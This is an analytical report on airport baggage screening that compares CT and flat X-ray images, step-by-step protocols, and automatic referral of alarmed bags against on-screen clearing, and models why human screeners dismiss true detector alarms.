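If officers are to resolve most alarms on screen, it matters how well they can tell true alarms from false ones. In their 2019 experiment, Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger tested this with 84 hold-baggage screeners from two international airports. Half used flat images from two viewpoints in their jobs, and the other half used CT images that they could rotate and slice. The researchers randomly assigned screeners from both groups to be tested with one kind of image or the other.

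Everyone judged 256 images, half of which contained an IED. The harmless bags all held something that sets off false alarms, such as cheese or certain liquids. Every image therefore had an alarm, as it would at work, and the alarms marked the same objects in the flat and the CT versions. The screeners had 90 seconds per image and got no feedback.

| | Tested with flat images | Tested with CT images |
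|---|---|---|
| Time on harmless bags, screeners used to flat images | 8 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Time on harmless bags, screeners used to CT | 11 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Sensitivity (d′), all screeners | 1.80 | 1.97 |

The difference in sensitivity was not quite significant (p = 0.065). Screeners who rejected 10% of the harmless bags would find 70% of the bombs at a d′ of 1.80 and 75% at 1.97. The CT images had lower resolution, but the researchers suggest that being able to rotate and slice them made up for this.

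Screeners used to CT did significantly better with both kinds of image than those used to flat images (2.05 against 1.72). The researchers think that working with three-dimensional images gives people a richer idea of what objects look like. However, the screeners weren't randomly assigned to their jobs, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the result. The analysis allowed only for some of these, including age. With flat images, the screeners used to CT also rejected more of the harmless bags.

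CT images take longer to inspect, but an airport that switches to CT may need less total viewing time because the detector sends fewer bags to screeners. Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger assumed false-alarm rates of 35% for the older machines and 15% for CT. At those rates, screeners would view 525 of 1,500 bags with the older machines and 225 with CT. Screeners used to flat images would need 70 minutes to view the 525 bags and 45 minutes to view the 225.

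Latscha, Merks and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting bombs in hold baggage*, removed the difference in image quality. They randomly assigned 51 professional screeners to see the same 256 bags either as two fixed views or as a three-dimensional image they could rotate and slice. Half the bags contained an IED. As noted earlier, the three-dimensional images helped screeners find more bombs, especially in cluttered bags. Sensitivity was higher by both d′ and dₐ, so the extra hits didn't come from a greater readiness to reject bags.

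CASRA reports that screeners took longer on average to inspect three-dimensional images, but that the difference was significant only for cluttered bags without a bomb. The screeners had long experience with flat images and had never used CT at work, which if anything should have favoured the flat images.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Rotation and slicing may have helped in 2019 too, with the lower resolution cancelling most of the benefit, or the 2019 experiment may have been too small to confirm a modest advantage. If CT images are still less sharp than flat ones, the 2025 result slightly overstates the advantage an airport would get from real CT machines. CASRA itself recommends switching to CT only where image quality is adequate. In the United States, where CT has long been the norm for checked baggage, the finding is mainly a reason to make sure officers rotate and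 slice the images of cluttered bags.

### The price of clearing more alarms

The table uses the d′ of each group of screeners in the 2019 results to estimate the share of bombs they would dismiss if they cleared a given share of false alarms.

| False alarms cleared | Bombs dismissed, screeners used to flat images | Bombs dismissed, screeners used to CT |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19% | 11% |
| 90% | 33% | 22% |
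| 95% | 47% | 34% |

If skill stays the same, raising the clearance rate from 80% to 90% halves the number of needless searches, but it also roughly doubles the number of bombs dismissed among screeners used to CT. An airport whose clearance rate rises should therefore check whether its officers have become better at reading images or just more willing to clear bags, since either change would reduce the number of bags opened.

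These figures rely on d′, which assumes an equal spread of evidence. If the spread is unequal, as Sterchi and colleagues suspect, the losses would grow more slowly from row to row. Officers at Punta Gorda may also be more skilled than the screeners in the experiment, or have better images. The fact that they clear more than 80% of their alarms is not evidence that they would dismiss a tenth of the bombs.

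### A step-by-step protocol

A protocol for resolving alarms could improve officers' judgement without new machines. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018), in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, compared flat images, CT images, and CT images with such a protocol. Protocols were already available for CT, but nobody had tested whether they worked. Airports and regulators treat the steps as sensitive.

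Sensitivity was higher with the protocol than in either of the other conditions. Without a protocol, it didn't differ between flat and CT images, in line with the 2019 comparison. In *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, a conference presentation of the same comparison, Isenschmid, Hättenschwiler and colleagues (2019) add that the protocol made screeners slower and their criterion more neutral, meaning they leaned less towards one answer.

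A more neutral criterion would increase the number of searches. In most of the experiments described earlier, screeners leaned towards clearing bags. If these screeners did too, with a d′ of 1.97 and a criterion of 0.4, they would find 72% of the bombs and reject 8% of the harmless bags. Moving the criterion to zero, with no gain in skill, would raise these figures to 84% and 16%. The protocol also raised skill, so the actual trade-off should be better. But an airport that introduces such a protocol should expect more searches, at least at first.

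The protocol may have helped by directing screeners to the right evidence, but screeners also took longer when using it, and the extra time alone may explain the improvement. Testing a group told to take more time, but given no steps, would separate the two explanations. If time alone explains the improvement, an airport could get the same benefit with a simpler instruction.

In the United States, officers may have that time. At 654 bags an hour and an alarm rate of 5%, a scanner sends about 33 images an hour to the screens. One officer handling them all would have nearly two minutes for each, while experienced screeners spent 13 seconds on a harmless CT image. The conveyor sets a tighter limit, leaving about 45 seconds before a bag reaches the fork, but that is still more than three times what those screeners needed. At an alarm rate of 15%, the officer would receive 98 images an hour and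 have about 37 seconds for each, and a slow protocol could become a problem when several alarms arrived together.

US officers already follow a TSA protocol, which may differ from the one in the experiment. The result is good evidence that a protocol can help, but it gives no evidence of how much the TSA's protocol helps.

### Bombs that set off no alarm

Better images and protocols can't help with a bomb that the detector fails to mark, because no officer receives its image. Suppose that the detector marks a share h of the bombs, and that officers uphold a share u of those alarms. For checked baggage,

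joint hit rate = h × u

At a cabin checkpoint where screeners view every image, they may also find a share v of the bombs that the detector missed:

joint hit rate = h × u + (1 − h) × v

The extra term makes the choice of detector setting much more important for checked baggage. The next table applies the hit rates of two simulated detectors described earlier, the standard one (86%) and the low-alarm one (60%), to 100 test IEDs. It assumes that screeners uphold 80% of true alarms and find 68% of the unmarked IEDs they see. The 68% figure is the minimum for one group in the experiment on miscues.

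| Detector hit rate | IEDs stopped, checked baggage | IEDs stopped, cabin baggage |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 69 | 78 |
| 60% | 48 | 75 |

Switching to the low-alarm setting would let through 21 more IEDs in checked baggage but only 3 more at the checkpoint, where screeners catch most of the bombs the detector misses. Even if checked-baggage officers upheld every true alarm, they could not stop more bombs in scanned bags than the detector flags. The real hit rates of checked-baggage detectors are secret, so the table can show only how the two arrangements differ.

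If the detector misses a bomb, an officer will see the image of the bag only if a harmless object in it sets off an alarm. With false alarms in 5% of bags, that would happen for about one missed bomb in twenty, and the alarm would draw the officer's attention to the wrong object. At the 35% rate of older machines, it would have happened for about one in three. Reducing false alarms therefore means that officers see fewer of the bags the detector misjudged, but this loss is small compared with the number of searches avoided.

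Showing officers every image would close the gap, but one scanner running at full speed handles 654 bags an hour. At 13 seconds per image, officers would need 142 minutes to view an hour's bags, compared with about 7 minutes for only the bags that alarm.

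## Cabin baggage: clearing alarms on screen or searching every alarmed bag

Screeners at a cabin checkpoint normally see every bag, so an airport can automatically refer every alarmed bag for a search, rather than let screeners decide, and still have them look for what the detector missed. Most of the experiments described so far tested only on-screen resolution, and the benefit of automatic referral is calculated from their results. Hättenschwiler and colleagues compared the two procedures directly in 2018.

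### Two airports, three procedures

Researchers ran two experiments with screeners from two international airports. The screeners worked without an explosives detector, with one whose alarms they could clear on screen, or with one whose alarms automatically sent the bag to be searched. Detection was best when every alarmed bag was searched. The joint false-alarm rate of screeners and detector was slightly higher under this procedure, but the researchers considered that acceptable for a working checkpoint.

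The detector helped most with screeners who had less than a year in the job, who found substantially more IEDs and more bare explosives with it. Experienced screeners already found IEDs well without the detector, and it helped them only with bare explosives. The screeners at the two airports also differed in how familiar they were with automated aids, so experience may not fully explain the difference. New screeners are common, and made up nearly half of the participants in the electronics experiment.

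In *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage* (2019), Sterchi, one of the researchers, links each gain to a procedure. When screeners could clear alarms on screen, the detector helped only inexperienced screeners, and only in detecting IEDs. Detection of bare explosives improved only when screeners could not overrule an alarm. On this account, experienced screeners benefited from the detector only under that second procedure.

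The result was milder in the 2020 experiment with three detectors, where screeners who resolved alarms on screen still found many more bare explosives with a detector than without one. They saw each bag from two viewpoints, while the 2018 screeners saw it from only one. With a second view, a screener may have more reason to believe an alarm.

The false-alarm rate would not be only "slightly" higher with every machine. Under automatic referral, the joint rate is at least as high as the detector's own. With the standard detector from 2020, referral would have sent at least 20% of harmless bags to secondary search, but screeners upheld only about a tenth of those alarms. The increase can be small only if the detector gives few false alarms or screeners were already upholding many of them.

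### Who may clear an alarm

The European Union requires screeners to resolve alarms to their own satisfaction, but the published text does not specify how, or whether looking at the image is enough.

Airports can't make this choice themselves. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, on an EU-funded checkpoint design project called XP-DITE, describes rules that prescribe how staff first screen a bag and resolve an alarm, and that forbid airports from substituting other processes. Airports also couldn't use estimates of passenger risk to vary how much they screened each person. That would probably rule out the risk-based detector in the 2020 experiment, which was switched off for three bags in four.

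These rules set minimum detection rates for most types of equipment, but when the project reported, they set none for the checkpoint as a whole. A detector could therefore meet its standard at an airport where screeners dismissed half of its true alarms.

The detection rates are secret. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) runs a common testing programme for security equipment, and the XP-DITE researchers could use its results only under strict conditions. The public knows the standards mainly by what they allow. The manufacturer Smiths Detection (2017) announced that airports using its machine, the first to pass the C1 standard for cabin baggage, could stop searching cabin bags at random. Passengers can leave electronics in their bags if the machine meets C2, and C3 extends this to liquids, according to Future Airport's *What will change for security operators when their airports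 switch*. An airport could make all of these changes whether it clears alarms on screen or searches every alarmed bag.

In the United States, officers may clear alarms on checked baggage by examining the image, under a TSA protocol that the National Research Council outlined. The TSA does not publish its detailed checkpoint procedures. In the United Kingdom, the announcements from Gatwick and Edinburgh cover what passengers may leave in their bags, not how staff resolve alarms. CASRA reported in 2019 that some countries let screeners resolve alarms on screen and others automatically referred alarmed bags for a search, but it didn't name any of the countries.

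### Can people identify a material by eye?

Point FWD, a company that advises airports on security equipment, writes in *Human-machine interaction in future AvSec screening* that many countries forbid screeners from resolving explosives alarms on screen because the human eye can't distinguish materials. It names no country and cites no rule. CASRA's account supports only the weaker claim that practice varies.

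The reason Point FWD gives is largely sound. The colours of an X-ray image sort materials into three groups by atomic number, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, and most explosives fall into the lowest group. Much ordinary organic material, such as food, falls into the same group, so a screener learns very little from the colour alone.

Screeners can tell true alarms from false ones to some extent, though. In the 2020 experiment, they upheld about half of the true alarms on bare explosives and roughly a tenth of all false alarms. That gives a d′ of about 1.3, where zero would mean they saw no difference. They must have used something besides colour, perhaps an object's shape or the things around it. The better argument for banning on-screen clearing is that they still cleared about half of the bare explosives the detector had marked.

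Screeners may still struggle to tell explosives from harmless organic material in three-dimensional CT images of cabin bags. Nobody had tested this as of 2019, but CASRA reported that observations at airports with CT machines suggested they did. It advised airports that keep on-screen resolution to teach screeners that some explosives look like harmless material, and to take a risk-based approach to secondary search when a screener can't resolve an alarm.

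### What each extra explosive costs

The earlier experiments make it possible to estimate what an airport would gain and lose by switching from on-screen resolution to automatic referral. If screeners treat bags without an alarm the same way under both procedures, then

extra explosives stopped = detector's hit rate × share of true alarms dismissed

extra needless searches = detector's false-alarm rate × share of false alarms dismissed

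The last column of the table assumes simulated explosives in 1% of bags. The first row also assumes that the detector marks bare explosives at its overall hit rate of 86%.

| Target and experiment | Extra explosives stopped, per 100 | Extra searches, per 100 harmless bags | Extra searches per extra explosive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare explosives, standard detector (2020) | 43 | 17–18 | About 41 |
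| Bombs in electronics, in trays (2022) | 32 | 9 | 28 |
| Bombs in electronics, in bags (2022) | 41 | 9 | 23 |
| IEDs not built into electronics, false alarms only (2025) | At most 7 | At most 8 | Not known |

Referral gains most where screeners are worst at judging alarms. For an IED with recognisable parts, they uphold nearly every true alarm anyway.

Referral also makes it less important whether electronics stay in the bag. In the electronics experiment, leaving them in lowered the joint hit rate from 54% to 39%. If every marked bag had gone to secondary search, the rates would have been about 85% and 80%, because only the unmarked bombs would still have depended on the screener. Huegli and colleagues recommend referral for both arrangements, but no group in their experiment worked under it, so their recommendation is based on the same calculation.

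The extra searches seem less wasteful when compared with the random searches that certified machines have made unnecessary. An airport that searches 5% of bags at random will search about 5% of the bags that contain test explosives. If it instead searches only the bags that set off a CT detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, it does slightly more work but searches 90% of the bags that contain explosives.

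Real bombs are so rare that stopping each extra one would take far more searches. Even if one bag in a million held a bomb, which is far above the true rate, switching to referral would mean between 230,000 and 420,000 extra searches for each extra bomb stopped. At a minute each, those searches would take one person two to four years of work. Many would think this worthwhile, since a bomb on board can kill hundreds of people, but the amount of searching explains why airports look for a method that takes less work.

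All these figures count an explosive as stopped once its bag goes to secondary search, since the simulator experiments end with the screener's decision. An officer at the search table can also be wrong, and may become less careful after a long run of harmless bags. Suppose screeners uphold a share u of true alarms under on-screen resolution. Referral then stops more explosives as long as

search success under referral / search success under on-screen resolution > u

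For bare explosives, where u was about one half in 2020, searches would have to become half as effective before referral lost its advantage. For the IEDs in the 2025 experiment, u was at least 0.91 in the group with only false alarms, so the gain would disappear if searches became a tenth less effective. An airport considering referral therefore needs to covertly test its bag searches as well as its screeners.

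### When the search table becomes the bottleneck

The strongest practical objection to automatic referral concerns queues. Sterchi and Schwaninger (2016), in *A first simulation on optimizing EDS for cabin baggage screening regarding throughput*, examined it with a computer model of a checkpoint, using settings from an experiment with screeners and a study of how checkpoint staff work. They varied the detector's false-alarm rate, the screeners' experience, and the time an officer needed to resolve an alarm by testing for traces of explosive.

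The model simulated one hour of screening 200 times for each of 192 combinations. CASRA points out that observing the resulting 38,400 hours at a single checkpoint would take about six years.

The checkpoint handled fewer passengers as the detector's false-alarm rate rose. According to Sterchi, it handled more when officers resolved alarms quickly and when screeners themselves rejected few harmless bags, since those bags also need a search. CASRA bases its 5% limit for false alarms on this work.

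A simple calculation shows why the limit is fairly sharp. Suppose that a lane screens 300 bags an hour and that one officer needs a minute on average to test an alarmed bag. If bags arrive at random and test times vary, queueing theory gives

average wait = test time × b / (1 − b)

where b is the share of the hour in which the officer is busy.

| Bags with an alarm | Officer busy | Average wait before the test |
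|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 20 seconds |
| 10% | 50% | 1 minute |
| 15% | 75% | 3 minutes |
| 20% | 100% | Grows without limit |

The figures for the lane are invented, and a real officer also has to search bags that screeners reject for other reasons. But in general, waits grow faster than the alarm rate. In this example, doubling the rate from 5% to 10% triples the wait, and doubling it again brings the lane to a halt. The time per test matters as much as the number of alarms. If each test took two minutes, the queue would grow without limit at a 10% alarm rate. The 5% figure therefore applies to quick trace tests and wouldn't hold where officers unpack every alarmed bag by hand.

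Alarms were also important in a separate simulation, *Effects of baggage volume and alarm rate on airport security* (2016), where the number of passengers a checkpoint could handle was highly sensitive to the alarm rate but did not depend on the volume of baggage.

It is uncertain whether today's detectors keep false alarms under 5%, as CASRA thought CT machines might. Point FWD gives them a "single digit false alarm rate", which could mean 2% or 9%. Airports know their own rates, which matter more to the decision than any published range. They need the rate for ordinary passengers' bags at busy times, because certification tests can understate it, as they did for checked baggage.

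An overloaded search table can also lead screeners to stop following the procedure. CASRA observes that security staff sometimes depart from the prescribed process when they find an easier or quicker way. If screeners are only instructed to refer alarmed bags, a long queue gives them an obvious reason to start clearing alarms on screen again. They can't do this if the conveyor diverts every alarmed bag.

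### Bags the detector has cleared

Even if every alarmed bag is automatically sent for a search, screeners must still inspect every image for weapons and for bombs the detector missed. CASRA advises including the images with an alarm because of miscues, in which the detector marks the wrong item.

In a newer procedure, called image on alarm, a screener sees a bag's image only if software has marked something in it. Explosives detection alone isn't enough, because any gun in a bag with no suspicious material would pass unseen. Cabin checkpoints that use image on alarm therefore also need software that recognises weapons by their shape.

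In 2022, CASRA's *News & Newsletter* described the idea as a future possibility for at least a share of cabin bags. EU rules already provided for auto-clear software by January 2023. In a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, a Smiths Detection representative describes, in the present tense, a procedure in which operators see only the flagged bags and the rest move on without human inspection. This manufacturer's description doesn't show how many airports work this way or under what conditions regulators allow it. The article also mentions detection software in development for a further ECAC standard, "C4-limited".

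Point FWD proposes that screeners could clear false alarms from the shape-recognition software on screen, while bags with explosives alarms would be searched. People can recognise a gun or a pair of scissors in an image, but they can't check an explosives alarm in the same way. This fits the experiments, in which screeners did well with guns and badly with bare explosives. It also reduces the number of searches. If both kinds of software gave false alarms on 5% of bags, independently of each other, referring every alarm would mean searching almost 10% of bags.

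The next table shows estimates of how many of 100 test IEDs each procedure would stop with a CT detector that marks 90 of them. For IEDs with recognisable parts, the estimates assume that screeners uphold 89% of true alarms and find 68% of unmarked bombs, the minimum figures for the miscues-only group in the 2025 experiment. For bombs in electronics, the estimates use the bag group's rates of 46% and 18% respectively.

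| Procedure | IEDs with recognisable parts | Bombs in electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners see every image and resolve alarms on screen | 87 | 43 |
| Screeners see every image, all alarms go to search | 97 | 92 |
| Image on alarm, screeners resolve alarms on screen | 80 | 41 |
| Image on alarm, all explosives alarms go to search | 90 | 90 |

With a detector this good, an airport that hides the images of cleared bags from screeners would miss 7 more recognisable IEDs in 100, but hardly any more bombs in electronics, because screeners seldom found those without an alarm. An airport that lets screeners overrule alarms would miss 10 more recognisable IEDs in 100 and about 49 more bombs in electronics in 100. Switching from full inspection with on-screen resolution to image on alarm with automatic referral would therefore stop more bombs of both kinds, even though screeners would not see images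 of most bags.

The result depends heavily on the detector's hit rate, as it does with checked baggage, because in both cases nobody sees the images the detector clears. The estimate also leaves out guns and knives, and screeners would find only those that the shape software flagged. It assumes that screeners' skill would stay the same, but they would see far fewer images, and a larger share would contain a threat, so they might take more care and reject bags more readily.

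Image on alarm would also limit what an airport can learn from TIP, because a projected threat can test a screener only if the screener sees the image. TIP could still measure how screeners respond to alarms, but not what they might have found in the bags the software cleared. To find out what those bags contain, the airport would need to run covert tests or show screeners a random sample of the cleared images.

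Point FWD expects the procedure to save space and staff. The lane would no longer need a primary screener beside it, and officers could screen both cabin and hold baggage remotely. It warns that faster lanes may just move the queue to border control.

### A small experiment with hidden images

Zhou's 2026 subway experiment is one of the few tests of a format that hides cleared images. Its 18 graduate students searched for guns, knives, scissors and cutters, which appeared in 30% of the images, and had nine seconds for each. Every student judged 100 images with each of three formats:

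- a simple alarm, which labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe";
- a graded alarm, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain verdicts;
- a format that hid the "Safe" images, so that the student only rechecked those marked "Danger".

Zhou calls the last format "automated decision", a term other researchers use for automatic referral. But the students could still clear an image marked "Danger", so the format corresponds to image on alarm with on-screen resolution.

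Eighteen students worked in three groups of six, using aids that were right on 70%, 80% or 90% of images. With the simple alarm, students and aid together outperformed the aid alone at every level, but their advantage in d′ shrank from about 70% to 41% to 11% as the aid's accuracy rose. With the graded alarm, the students did about as well as with the simple one at the two lower levels. At 90%, their d′ fell to 1.87, significantly lower than with the simple alarm and well below the aid's own 2.56.

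Zhou thinks the extra messages confused people when the aid was nearly always right. The same six students did better with the simple alarm, so they weren't just poor searchers. But six is a very small sample, and graded alerts helped the students in the chemical-plant experiment by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk. The results may differ because the chemical-plant students had only the grade to judge by, whereas Zhou's could look at the image.

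The experiment provides little evidence on whether hiding images is safe. Zhou left that format out of the d′ comparison because hiding part of the set changes the task. The settings imply that the format hid 9 of every 30 prohibited items when the aid was least accurate and 3 when it was most accurate, and students could not find those items. Zhou says this is why students with the least accurate aid had so little faith in the format. Professional screeners looking for much rarer explosives might respond differently to all three formats.

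Zhou's settings do suggest a compromise that airports could test: refer the most certain alarms automatically and let screeners resolve the rest. With the 90% aid, "Danger" in the graded format covered 80% of prohibited items and about 4% of harmless images. "Warning" covered another 10% of prohibited items and about 6% of harmless images. In 10,000 bags, of which 100 held a threat, the numbers would be:

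| Alarm | Bags marked | Threats among them | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | About 504 | 80 | 16% |
| "Warning" | About 576 | 10 | 2% |

Automatically searching only the bags that trigger "Danger" alarms would cut automatic searches by more than half. Even if screeners misjudged every warning, they could dismiss at most 10 threats in 100. These proportions come from a simulated aid that looked for weapons, and the reduction in searches would depend on how well a real explosives detector can grade the certainty of its alarms.

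## Why screeners dismiss alarms: the explanations compared

Screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms in some experiments and at most 13% in another. Researchers usually attribute such dismissals to the cry-wolf effect. Screeners might also dismiss a true alarm because they see nothing in the marked area that looks like a threat, because they reject only about as many bags as they expect to be dangerous, or because the risk doesn't seem to justify the trouble of a search.

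### The cases side by side

The table covers experiments in which professional screeners could clear explosives alarms on cabin bags. The last column gives the share of threats that screeners found among those that triggered no alarm. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Task | Target | PPV | True alarms dismissed | False alarms dismissed | Missed threats caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector (2020) | Bare explosives | 30% | About 50% | 87–92% | – |
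| Standard detector (2020) | IEDs | 30% | At most 24% | 87–92% | – |
| Low-alarm detector (2020) | IEDs | 50% | – | – | At least 47% |
| Risk-based detector (2020) | IEDs | 30% | – | – | At least 73% |
| Electronics in trays (2022) | IEDs | 26% | 42% | 87% | 40% |
| Electronics in bags (2022) | IEDs | 26% | 54% | 92% | 18% |
| Miscue experiment (2025), three groups | IEDs | 60% | At most 9–13% | – | At least 60–72% |

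The 2022 dismissal rates come directly from Huegli and colleagues. Most of the other rates are estimates from published averages. The 2020 range for false alarms covers all harmless bags together because a false alarm has no target.

### Distrust learned from false alarms

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, credit Breznitz (1984) with observing that people may stop responding altogether after very many false alarms. Milder distrust delays their responses. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues describe, people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and slowly when only 25% were.

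Meyer (2001, 2004) argued that a detector's two kinds of error affect people separately. False alarms lower compliance, and misses lower reliance.

On both accounts, screeners' responses depend on the detector's record. Since a red frame looks the same whatever it surrounds, screeners should dismiss true alarms about equally often for every kind of explosive. With the standard detector, however, they dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives and at most a quarter of those on IEDs. The detector's record also can't explain why, in the electronics experiment, the bag group complied less with alarms and relied more on clear verdicts than the other group, since the detector made the same number of errors for both.

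Stated trust doesn't help the theory much either, since it had little relation to whether screeners followed the alarms.

Learned distrust should also grow with practice. It did in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, where students had no way to check an alarm. Differences between the groups widened from the first 100 decisions to the second, as students adjusted to how often their own alarms were true. The screeners in the electronics experiment judged two blocks of 192 images in random order. Comparing the blocks would show whether dismissals increased, but Huegli and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their screeners received no feedback during the test, so they could learn from a false alarm only if they recognised it as false.

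Distrust may still be one reason screeners dismiss alarms, since screeners complied most with the low-alarm detector, though the changed mix of alarms explains some of that difference. Huegli and colleagues call the cry-wolf effect in their electronics experiment moderate, because screeners upheld true alarms far more often than false ones.

Wiczorek and Meyer instead suspect that people underuse a good aid because they treat it as a teammate and share the decisions with it. People would do better to leave every decision to whichever of the two is more accurate. The results fit this idea. Without feedback, students working with an aid scored between what they and the aid each achieved alone, and this held for both the better aid and the worse one. A screener who treats an alarm as a colleague's opinion could override it often without distrusting it.

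### Threats that screeners can't see

If poor visibility is the cause, screeners should dismiss the most true alarms on the threats they are worst at finding unaided. The table fits this prediction, but screeners can also catch more unmarked threats just by rejecting more bags. A better test is d′, which measures how well they tell threats from harmless items, regardless of how many they reject. For unmarked bombs in electronics, d′ was about 1.1 in trays, where screeners dismissed 42% of true alarms, and about 1.0 in bags, where they dismissed 54%. For unmarked IEDs in the 2025 group that had only ordinary false alarms, d′ was at least 2.0, and that group dismissed at most 9% of true alarms.

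But the PPV was also much higher in 2025, which could account for most of the gap. A screener who judges alarms with a d′ of 1.3, as in the electronics experiment, and tries to get the most answers right would dismiss 56% of the true alarms at a PPV of 26%. At a PPV of 60%, the same screener would dismiss 17%, despite being no better at telling true alarms from false ones.

The comparison between bare explosives and IEDs doesn't have this problem when limited to the standard detector, because the PPV was the same for both. Better visibility also helped in hold baggage, where CASRA reports that screeners found more bombs when they viewed three-dimensional images.

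Manzey and colleagues tested the role of checking more directly. In their second experiment, students could open an image that always showed whether an alarm was true, which took about eight seconds. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and 98% of their decisions on alarms were correct. Of the 32 students whose alarms had a PPV of 10% or 30%, only two ignored more than half by the second block. Checking left less time for their other task, placing orders for chemicals. Students with PPVs of 50% or less completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks.

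However, poor visibility doesn't explain why screeners in doubt clear the bag rather than reject it. When Sterchi and colleagues told screeners to reject more readily, the screeners did, so an unclear image doesn't force anyone to clear a bag. Something else must make clearing the default, and the most likely candidate is the expectation that an alarm is false.

### Matching rejections to true alarms

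People who have to guess often choose each answer about as often as it is correct. Suppose 30% of alarms are true and a screener can't tell which. A screener who responds to a random 30% of alarms will be right 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), while one who ignores every alarm will be right 70% of the time.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their participants matched in this way, while the rest took an all-or-none approach. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) describes matching as an intuitive response that persists even when money is at stake and outcomes have no pattern to exploit. Many people who match rate always choosing the more likely outcome as the better strategy once someone describes it to them. Explaining this to screeners could backfire,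 though, because when the PPV is low, ignoring every alarm gets the most answers right.

Individuals can also differ widely even when their average response rate is close to the PPV. When Manzey and colleagues gave students alarms with a PPV of 10% and no means of checking them, the group responded to about 16%. One student responded to nearly every alarm, four responded to about a fifth, and the rest ignored almost all of them. Across the three groups with PPVs of 50% or less, 16 of the 35 students ignored at least 90% of their alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and 3 responded to nearly all.

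The same could be true of the 2020 screening experiment, where average compliance was within two percentage points of the PPV for each detector. A breakdown by screener would show whether a few screeners cleared nearly everything. If they did, an airport might gain more from retraining them than from giving everyone new instructions.

Screeners didn't choose alarms at random, but they could have matched the number of alarmed bags they rejected to the number they expected to hold a bomb, and rejected the most suspicious ones. The next table compares the possible strategies with what screeners did in the electronics experiment. The calculated rows assume a PPV of 26% and a d′ of 1.3.

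| Strategy or group | True alarms upheld | False alarms upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Match at random | 26% | 26% |
| Match, choosing the most suspicious bags | 59% | 14% |
| Get the most answers right | 44% | 7% |
| Screeners, electronics in trays | 58% | 13% |
| Screeners, electronics in bags | 46% | 8% |

The tray group behaved almost exactly as clever matching predicts, while the bag group came close to maximizing correct answers. Both groups had the same PPV and the same information about the detector, so neither strategy explains both results. The close fits may be partly luck, since they depend on group averages and on a d′ estimated from the same data. Under either strategy, even a screener who doesn't distrust the machine will uphold fewer true alarms when most alarms are false.

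### Weighing a search against a bomb

A screener might also weigh the cost of missing a bomb (M) against the cost of a search (S), as in the earlier rule for when an alarmed bag is worth searching. If S counts for every search, including those that find a bomb, the rule becomes

p × M > S

where p is the chance that the bag holds a bomb. The break-even chance is therefore S/M. When most alarms are false, the two versions give almost the same answer.

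The screeners' decisions can be turned into an implied value for M/S. The criterion describes a bag that is just suspicious enough to reject, and the odds that such a bag holds a bomb are

odds at the criterion = odds before looking × e^(d′ × criterion)

In the electronics experiment, the odds before looking were 12 to 34. The formula gives a chance of 39% for the tray group and 48% for the bag group. The screeners therefore acted as if missing a bomb were only 2.5 and 2.1 times as bad as a search, respectively.

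It is hard to believe that any screener thinks so. They may have treated the exercise as a test in which all wrong answers count the same. Or they may have expected, from experience at work, far fewer true alarms than the experiment contained. If they assumed that 4% of alarms were true, the same decisions would imply that they consider missing a bomb 10 to 13 times as bad as a search.

A screener who thinks a bomb is unlikely will clear the same bags as one who thinks missing it is unimportant, so decisions alone can't show whether screeners dismiss alarms because of what they expect or because of how they weigh a miss against the effort of a search. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the PPV fixed and changing the penalty for a miss or the effort of a search, but none of the experiments in the first table did so.

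When Manzey and colleagues made a check take about 14 seconds instead of 8, their students checked only slightly less often. The students also treated needless responses and misses differently, although each mistake lost them two points. When 90% of alarms were true, many responded without checking and accepted the 10% risk of a needless response. When 90% were false, most wouldn't ignore an alarm without checking, although the risk of a miss was also 10%. The researchers suggest that the chemical-plant setting made misses seem worse, or that people find it more acceptable to be wrong by following an aid than by ignoring it.

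Screeners in the electronics experiment showed no such caution, possibly because they had to choose between clearing and rejecting, while the students could check an alarm and be certain.

### When a search is worth its cost

The cost of a search depends partly on how busy the search table is. Assume that a test takes one minute, that an officer's minute costs $1 and that a passenger's minute is worth $0.50. Under the queueing model used earlier for the checkpoint, one more bag adds

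passenger minutes = test time / (1 − b)²

where b is the share of the hour in which the officer is busy. This includes the delay to everyone behind. If the officer is busy a quarter of the time, the extra bag costs 1.8 passenger minutes, and the whole search costs about $2. If the officer is busy three-quarters of the time, it costs 16 passenger minutes, and the search costs $9.

The other figures in the table are also assumptions. One bag in a billion holds a real bomb, and missing it costs $1 billion. An alarm from the standard detector makes a bomb about 4.3 times as likely, which raises the chance to about 1 in 230 million. Failing to stop a test explosive costs $100 in retraining.

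| Situation | Chance of a threat | Expected cost of clearing | Cost of a search | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on a faulty product worth $2 | 30% | $0.60 | $1 | Clear |
| Alarm, test explosives only | 4% | $4 | $2 | Search |
| Alarm, real bombs, quiet table | 1 in 230 million | $4.30 | $2 | Search |
| Alarm, real bombs, busy table | 1 in 230 million | $4.30 | $9 | Clear |
| Screener would dismiss the alarm, all bombs are recognisable IEDs, quiet table | At most 1 in 870 million | At most $1.15 | $2 | Clear |
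| Screener would dismiss the alarm, all bombs are bare explosives, quiet table | 1 in 420 million | $2.40 | $2 | Search |

A PPV of 1 in 230 million is enough to justify a quick search for a bomb, but a PPV of 30% is not enough to justify a response to the faulty product. The last two rows use the dismissal rates for the standard detector. If bombs have recognisable parts, a screener can judge a marked object harmless reliably enough to skip the search, but not if they are bare explosives.

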